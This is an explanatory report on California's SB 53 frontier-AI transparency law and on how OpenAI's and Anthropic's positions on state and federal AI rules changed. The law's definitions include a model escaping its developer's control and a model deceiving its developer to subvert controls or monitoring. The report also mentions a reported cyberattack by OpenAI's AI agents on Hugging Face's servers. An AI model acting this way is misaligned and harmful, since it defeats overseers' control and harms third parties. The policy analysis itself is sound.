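# OpenAI's position on California's SB 53 and state transparency rules for frontier AI

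## What SB 53 requires and how it came about

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. No other state had enacted a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

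The law covers OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI opposed an earlier and stricter California bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to let developers satisfy the state's rules through European or federal commitments. By September 2026 it was listing SB 53 among the laws it had supported and asking for the law to be strengthened. How much OpenAI's position changed depends partly on what the two bills required of developers.

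### SB 1047 and OpenAI's opposition

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, applied to models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have had to hire an outside auditor. The bill barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it created a state Board of Frontier Models to write guidance and regulations. Penalties for harm could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

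On August 21, 2024, OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Most of the letter (OpenAI, 2024) is about which government should regulate frontier models, with very little about what the rules should be. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to handle. Kwon wrote that states would dilute that expertise if they competed with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks. Kwon wanted one set of federal policies instead of "a patchwork of state laws" and pointed to work already under way: President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments that leading labs had made to the White House, and bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed.

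Kwon also warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. This was the weaker part of the case. Kwon quoted a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state, but the quoted passage named no company that planned to do either.

Kwon left states room to write targeted rules on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and to help build data centers and power plants, but he did not include the safety of frontier models among their roles.

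Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the Assembly passed the bill a week later, on August 28. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, as OpenAI had wanted, but his reasons overlapped little with the company's. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He disagreed with OpenAI's main argument and left open the possibility of another state bill. In response to those who thought California had no role in the national security implications of AI, he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, so long as it was based on evidence.

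### The working group and the second bill

Newsom asked three experts to work out a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published its final report in June 2025. By then, the executive order that Kwon had cited was no longer in force.

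Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for policy that produces evidence. They reasoned that governments acting early, on thin evidence, may impose useless measures, but that if governments wait, capabilities may jump and it may be too late to prevent the harm. Because companies know most about their own models, the group wanted the state to make them disclose what they know and to give outsiders the means to check it, an approach it called "trust but verify". It recommended public information about safety practices and testing, whistleblower protections, third-party assessments, and a system for reporting harmful events after release, but it did not endorse a particular bill.

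The group also wanted states to work toward harmonizing rules across jurisdictions, because matching rules lower the cost of compliance. OpenAI later made the same argument. But Bommasani and colleagues wanted to leave room only for federal action that gives consumers a comparable degree of protection.

In July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations, announcing the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July version required annual outside audits starting in 2030. Amendments on September 5 removed the audits, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that they matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold for the strictest requirements from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. (Some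 early news reports still give the $10 million penalty.) The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, made a fair objection to the revenue threshold. They pointed out that the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, since small companies can build influential and risky models. The working group gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

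Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, supported the bill. The committee's September 11, 2025 lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of the Governor of California presented it as filling a gap left by the federal government (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

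### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

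Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
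- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither do lawful activities of the federal government.

### What developers must do

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
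| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
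| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also run an anonymous internal channel | At all times |

The law centers on the framework, in which a company explains how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The statute lists ten such topics and sets no minimum standard for any of them, but it requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for (Fortune, 2026). A company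 can still loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a reason for the change.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement the law, describes a division of labor in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. Without the audit requirement, which was removed, the law provides for little of that verification. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it does not have to pass an outside check. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

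The requirement to publish transparency reports is easier to meet, since developers can include the information in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

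Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, because models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them. Cal OES keeps these summaries confidential. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says it collects them and incident reports through a secure portal.

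### What counts as a critical safety incident

Four kinds of event trigger the duty to report:

1. **Tampering with or theft of model weights.** Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
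4. **Deception of the developer.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Stolen weights and lost control therefore count only if somebody is hurt or killed. Catastrophic harm is tied to the earlier definition, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Only deception can be reportable before any harm occurs, and only if the model deceived its own developer and every other condition is met. If a model broke into another company's computers, injured nobody, did less than $1 billion in damage and did not deceive its developer, the incident would fit none of the four definitions. In August 2026 an official of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that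 a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Developers send their 15-day incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can file reports there too. The 24-hour warning goes to the appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police. The office may let developers meet the reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about them, starting in 2027.

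### Whistleblowers and penalties

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. In court, if the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

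For the other duties, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer faces it for withholding a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents to the state but face no fine under it if they fail to. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of about $10 million for a first violation involving even the cheapest model it covered.

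### Preemption, the EU Code and CAISI

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law or state law overrides local law. Courts settle disputes about its scope. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The act overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

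The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Under the timetable, the Commission's AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Companies that sign the Code declare that they intend to follow it, and the Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether they do. OpenAI was among the first signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

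The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests AI models for national security risks. It grew out of the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, and MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

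## The August 2025 letter and what SB 53 took from it

On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Newsom to let the EU Code of Practice (CoP) and federal testing agreements stand in for California's own rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that California should "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" or "enter into a ...".

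This is deemed compliance, in which a developer counts as meeting one law because it has met, or signed up to, another standard. Lehane's version covered all of the state's requirements, so a developer that qualified would have owed California no safety framework, transparency report or incident report. A developer could qualify by signing, without having to follow the Code or act on what federal testers found. Elsewhere in the letter, Lehane wrote of "integrating the provisions" of the Code and the CAISI agreements into a compliance pathway, which sounds stricter, but he described no way to check whether a developer followed those provisions.

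OpenAI already qualified through its federal agreement and had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the Code. Anthropic would probably have qualified through its own federal agreement too.

### Lehane's arguments

Lehane's main argument was that the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. This is partly right, since both the Code and SB 53 call for a written safety framework and incident reports from the largest developers. But SB 53 makes developers publish safety documents, while the Code mostly has them inform regulators and calls for publication only where necessary. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out this difference in an annotated copy of the letter he published in September 2025. Under Lehane's proposal, a company that signed the Code could have withheld the documents that SB 53 was written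 to make public.

The day after the letter, OpenAI (2025) published a post that repeated the request and warned that some of the 1,000 bills then before the states could create a patchwork. The company did not say how many of those bills dealt with frontier models, and most bills never become law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) compares the bill with one close counterpart, New York's RAISE Act, which had passed both houses of that state's legislature. The New York bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Those are real differences, but a developer could meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one. Lehane's request would also have left New York's rules in place unless New York copied California.

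The argument about expertise was stronger. Lehane wrote that federal and European bodies could carry out testing "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that require sensitive information or national security expertise. But SB 53 required developers to disclose their own assessments rather than requiring California to test models, and even the July version left audits to outside firms. Federal testing of whether a model can help build a weapon does not inform the public about the safeguards a company has promised, or protect an employee who reports that the company broke its promise. Brundage also doubted that the federal government had the capacity to do the testing. He put CAISI's technical staff at about 12 and wrote that a hiring freeze was making it hard to recruit more.

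Lehane also argued that states should encourage developers to work with the best-equipped agencies. An exemption from state law would have given developers without a federal agreement a strong incentive to sign one, but it would have rewarded OpenAI for an agreement it already had.

Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies can more easily bear. The bill's revenue threshold largely did so already, even before legislators raised it in September. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told Nolan (*California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, 2025) that training a model on the scale the law covers costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a tiny startup could afford. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still thought the law could drive startups out, and warned of 50 different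 state regimes. A well-funded startup could train a frontier model before its revenue reached the threshold, and would then owe the law's lighter duties. Deemed compliance would have helped it only if it had signed the Code or reached an agreement with a federal agency.

Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. The first claim is plausible, since California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. The second depends on the size of the burden, which he did not estimate. It also fits badly with his suggestion that California accept the code written under the EU's AI Act as a standard, because if regulating American developers helps China, that act does so too.

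The letter's two historical comparisons add little to its argument. Lehane asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace and technology industries, which assumes that SB 53 would hold back AI. He also warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents of new housing have used lawsuits under it to delay construction. SB 53 has no approval step, and only the Attorney General can sue over its transparency duties. The CEQA comparison works better as a warning that a law's effects can expand over time. OpenAI's post attributed CEQA's effect on housing to a poor understanding of the law's broader impacts, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally. Still, adding an approval requirement to SB 53 would take new legislation.

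### Brundage's objections

Brundage thought the letter was misleading and gave his reasons in the annotations and in a thread that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #14*. His first objection was that signing a code is different from obeying it. A company could break the Code in ways that the EU chose to ignore, perhaps under pressure from the US government, or follow it in Europe while offering Californians models that fell short of it.

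OpenAI's best answer is that the Code is backed by binding law, which the Commission enforces. But the Commission could not start enforcing it until August 2026, so for the first year, signing the Code would have exempted a developer from California's requirements while the Commission could not penalize it. The answer also does not cover models offered only outside Europe.

Brundage next objected that California would have no way to verify compliance with the Code or enforce it. This is true, but it is not always a flaw. Governments often rely on each other's inspections, and a second regulator watching the same conduct may add more cost than safety. How well relying on another regulator works depends on whether that regulator does its job, and Lehane proposed no fallback if it did not.

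The CAISI route was weaker still. Brundage noted that the agreement was voluntary, that OpenAI could leave it, and that CAISI was not a regulator and could not make a company act on a worrying result. He complained in the thread that the letter equated such an agreement with the EU's "imperfect but real regulation." One could reply that testers with direct access to a model may learn more than anyone can from a published summary, and that California could have ended the exemption for any developer that left its agreement. But Lehane did not propose that condition, and under his wording a developer that had left its agreement could have argued that it still qualified.

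### The federal route in the law

The California Legislature put a much narrower form of deemed compliance into section 22757.13, SB 53's section on incident reports. Under subdivision (h), Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Under subdivision (i), a developer that wants to follow the designated document declares its intent to the office, and California then treats the developer as complying with the section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Subdivision (j) requires the office to revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

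| | Lehane's request | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State duties covered | All of them | Incident reporting only |
| What a developer can rely on | The EU Code or a similar framework, or an agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that Cal OES has designated |
| Minimum standard | None | Substantially equivalent to California's reporting rules, or stricter |
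| What the developer has to do | Sign | Declare its intent and meet the standard |
| Consequence in California if it falls short | None | A violation of SB 53 |

The EU Code cannot qualify because it is not federal. A CAISI agreement cannot qualify because an agreement with one company is not a law, regulation or guidance document. CAISI guidance could qualify if it set reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A federal standard can qualify even if it never requires a report to California, so the law partly accommodates Lehane's point about duplication.

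Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue signs the EU Code. A few months later it loses control of a frontier model during internal use, and a person is injured. The company knows about the incident and tells no one.

Under Lehane's rule, the company's signature already makes it compliant with California's requirements, so the Attorney General has no case against it for failing to report, and any penalty is up to the European Commission. Under SB 53, the company must report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, despite its signature, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

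Suppose Cal OES had designated a federal rule with a 10-day deadline, and the company had declared it would follow that rule. The company could then report to the federal agency alone. But if it reported on day 12, it would violate California law, even though California's own deadline had not passed.

This second case remains hypothetical, since Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal standard as of early December 2026. Its first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there are no official public figures yet on how developers use even the ordinary reporting system.

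In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) presented the route as the law's answer to duplicate rules. He agreed with OpenAI that overseeing national security matters involves working jointly with the federal government, and that businesses should not face conflicting requirements. But he wanted California to align only with national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", a condition that Lehane's letter did not include. He also asked the legislature to keep SB 53's "high bar" in any such alignment.

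The route may not have come from the letter. Newsom's working group had recommended harmonization in June, two months before Lehane wrote it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor may have passed on some of what OpenAI wanted, but that is a guess.

### The September amendments

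The same caution applies to the September 5 amendments. Besides removing the audits and raising the revenue threshold, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to Cal OES, and exempted reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on misleading claims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes responded to opponents' concerns, but did not specify which changes addressed which opponents.

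Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, linked the law's weakening to lobbying by the tech industry, but that claim is too general to credit OpenAI with any one change. The higher revenue threshold fits Lehane's request to spare smaller developers. It fits poorly with the position of the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who objected to a revenue threshold. But Anthropic also wanted the bill to focus on large companies.

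### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Jason Kwon, who wrote OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, denied that OpenAI opposed its successor, SB 53. He said in October 2025 that the company had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

He may be right in a formal sense. Lehane never names SB 53 or asks for a veto in his letter, and the committee's list of opponents does not include OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reported that two trade groups whose members included some of the large AI companies, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Even if OpenAI was a member, that alone would not show that it agreed with them.

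Several journalists described OpenAI as an opponent of the bill anyway. GovTech listed OpenAI and Meta among its largest and most vocal opponents, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that OpenAI had lobbied against it. Neither cites an OpenAI lobbying filing. A filing would not by itself show that OpenAI opposed the bill, because California's disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took.

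The letter is still the best evidence of OpenAI's position on SB 53. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds read it as aimed directly at the core mechanisms of bills like SB 53, and it is hard to read it otherwise. Lehane wrote about California's requirements for frontier developers while the legislature was deciding on them, and his proposal would have exempted OpenAI from all of them. So there is strong evidence that OpenAI tried to escape the bill's requirements, but only weak evidence that it campaigned to defeat the bill.

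OpenAI had not endorsed the law but welcomed it when Newsom signed it. Nolan reported that the company told news outlets it was pleased California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". The statement did not mention the EU route, which the law had left out. Lehane went further, saying in a public statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to matching federal standards. He did not say which provisions the company had improved.

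### The Encode subpoena

Lehane's claim angered Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees that had co-sponsored the bill. On October 10, 2025, Calvin published an account of a subpoena he had received from OpenAI in August, while the legislature was considering SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Calvin kept quiet until Newsom signed the bill because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from it.

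OpenAI issued the subpoena in its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing the company over its original nonprofit mission and its governance. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine when an outside group joins a lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind Encode, whose funding was not fully public. He said the law firm's usual vendor had sent the deputy and called Calvin beforehand. He also published the nine document requests, which thezvi transcribed. Six mention Musk, which supports Kwon's explanation. But the seventh covers all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", with Musk's involvement as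 only one example.

Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. That explains why the request was so broad, but not why OpenAI needed an advocate's communications about a transparency bill for a lawsuit about its corporate structure. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53, which comes closer to a reason. The company was therefore using its litigation to look into the bill's supporters, whether or not it meant to frighten them.

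Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics. He wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were many ways to engage productively on something like SB 53.

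## Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and the two companies on federal preemption

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the amendments and in the last week before the legislature's deadline. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept European or federal commitments in place of California's rules. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill.

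Anthropic (2025) argued that SB 53 would formalize what it and many competitors already did, such as publishing safety frameworks and system cards. It said that as models became more powerful, a lab might be tempted to cut back its safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals, and that a legal duty on all labs would remove that temptation. This is a good argument for mandatory disclosure, but SB 53 only partly addresses the problem, since a company under competitive pressure can still weaken its framework.

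Anthropic had been less sure about SB 1047, an earlier bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because the bill's precise tests could quickly go out of date.

Anthropic also wanted SB 53 to go further. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just removed a similar power from the bill, along with outside audits. Anthropic's announcement did not ask them to restore the audits.

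### Voluntary agreements and legal duties

Both companies said they preferred federal rules. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", and OpenAI had told Wiener and Newsom much the same. But Anthropic concluded that California should act anyway, because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", while OpenAI, in its August letter, asked California to defer to commitments that developers had made elsewhere.

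OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange to the White House five months earlier. In a March 13, 2025, submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) suggested a partnership between the federal government and AI companies on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get help such as classified threat intelligence, and Congress would shield them from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. Overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, as Lehane noted, while California could have granted the August request by itself.

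The argument for this exchange is that companies have information the government needs, and relief from state law gives them a reason to share it. A company that left the partnership would presumably lose that relief, since Lehane offered it only to participants. But he did not say that participants would have to publish anything or fix problems that federal testers found. Anthropic wanted a law that made disclosure "mandatory, not optional".

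OpenAI moved from a voluntary approach to binding rules in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for federal law published on June 2, 2026. The blueprint called for legal duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire independent auditors. It would also require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. From then on, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that a voluntary federal agreement could not replace legal duties.

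They still disagreed about what states should do until Congress acts. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same month, would let states keep "full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wanted states to pass laws that mirrored one another and to stop at a few core elements. He warned them against "policy creep" and highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. OpenAI had therefore come to support state laws but, unlike Anthropic, only if they stayed within a common limit.

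### Federal attempts to limit state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times essay (LeadingAge Ohio, *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation*, 2025). The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Amodei later explained that it would have blocked states without offering a federal alternative (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025). OpenAI's March proposal was narrower, covering only rules on frontier model security and only companies that joined the partnership. The proposal does not show whether OpenAI wanted the broader moratorium.

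President Trump then tried another route, a December 2025 executive order that told two of his advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to prepare a recommendation for Congress. The White House released the recommendation on March 20, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described it as very broad preemption with very little federal policy to replace the state laws. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) pointed out that it did not itself change the law. It is not clear whether either company took a position on the order. But in February, before the recommendation, Anthropic (2026) announced a donation to Public First Action, a group that opposes preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

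On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not their use. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), though the draft does not distinguish that from preemption. State attorneys general would still enforce the standards.

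The draft allows tougher penalties than SB 53, up to $1 million per day. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Higher penalties do not resolve his objection, because he was worried about harms that states had not yet addressed.

Lehane called the congressional work "a productive step forward" in July and said many of its provisions deserved support, but he did not quite endorse it. Anthropic had set its own condition six days after the draft appeared. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company wanted Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that means a law at least as strong as the company's own framework, which would let the government block or deter dangerous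 releases. Anthropic said this authority went beyond existing proposals in Congress. The draft therefore would not have met Anthropic's condition, though the company did not mention it by name there.

The companies also disagreed on how much state law to preempt. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once a federal framework was in place. Anthropic's framework would override state laws only for specific functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and would not let a developer use federal compliance as a safe harbor from other state laws. OpenAI also opposed "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones.

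Suppose Congress requires developers to test their models and report the results but gives no agency the power to stop a release. A state then lets its attorney general ask a court to block a model that has failed its tests. OpenAI's wording would override the state law because that law regulates the same risk as the federal one. The state law would survive under Anthropic's wording, because Congress had not taken over the function of blocking releases and because such a weak federal law would not justify any preemption.

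In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of the blueprint, Khan (2026) warned that Congress could switch off state laws immediately, while CAISI would need years to develop its evaluation methods. OpenAI's plan allows for this gap by starting mandatory evaluations only when CAISI has enough expertise. The danger is smaller if federal disclosure duties begin on the day the state ones end, because SB 53 does not provide for government testing either. Khan agreed that disclosure was the part of the blueprint that Congress could set up fastest.

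By December 2026, Congress was moving away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier AI proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would preempt stronger state laws, and all would let the government block dangerous models. On both points they are closer to Anthropic's June proposal than to OpenAI's blueprint, under which CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release.

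| Date | Federal measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Proposal to exempt companies in a voluntary federal partnership from state frontier rules | Proposed it | Position on it not known; backed binding state duties in September | Lehane; Anthropic |
| Mid-2025 | 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, rejected by the Senate | Position not known; had proposed narrower preemption in March | Opposed | Amodei; Lehane |
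| December 2025 | Executive order seeking a recommendation on preemption | Position not known | Position on the order not known; funded a group opposed to preemption without stronger safeguards | Consumer Finance Monitor; Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, with three-year preemption | "A productive step forward" | No preemption without a federal law as strong as its own framework | Roll Call; Lehane; Anthropic |
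| December 2026 | Three proposals that leave stronger state laws in place | Position not known; its June blueprint sought preemption | Position not known; its June framework sought strict limits on preemption | Hashim and colleagues; OpenAI; Anthropic |

### Political spending

The fight over preemption also drew money into the 2026 midterm elections, much of it through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, the same month as OpenAI's letter to Newsom. It and its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

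OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the super PAC had taken in $75.8 million by June 30, 2026, so the couple supplied about a third of it. They had been expected to give another $25 million, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible about the distraction. Stan also reports that Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, while Transformer attributes $25 million to each of the firm's two founders.

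In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations.

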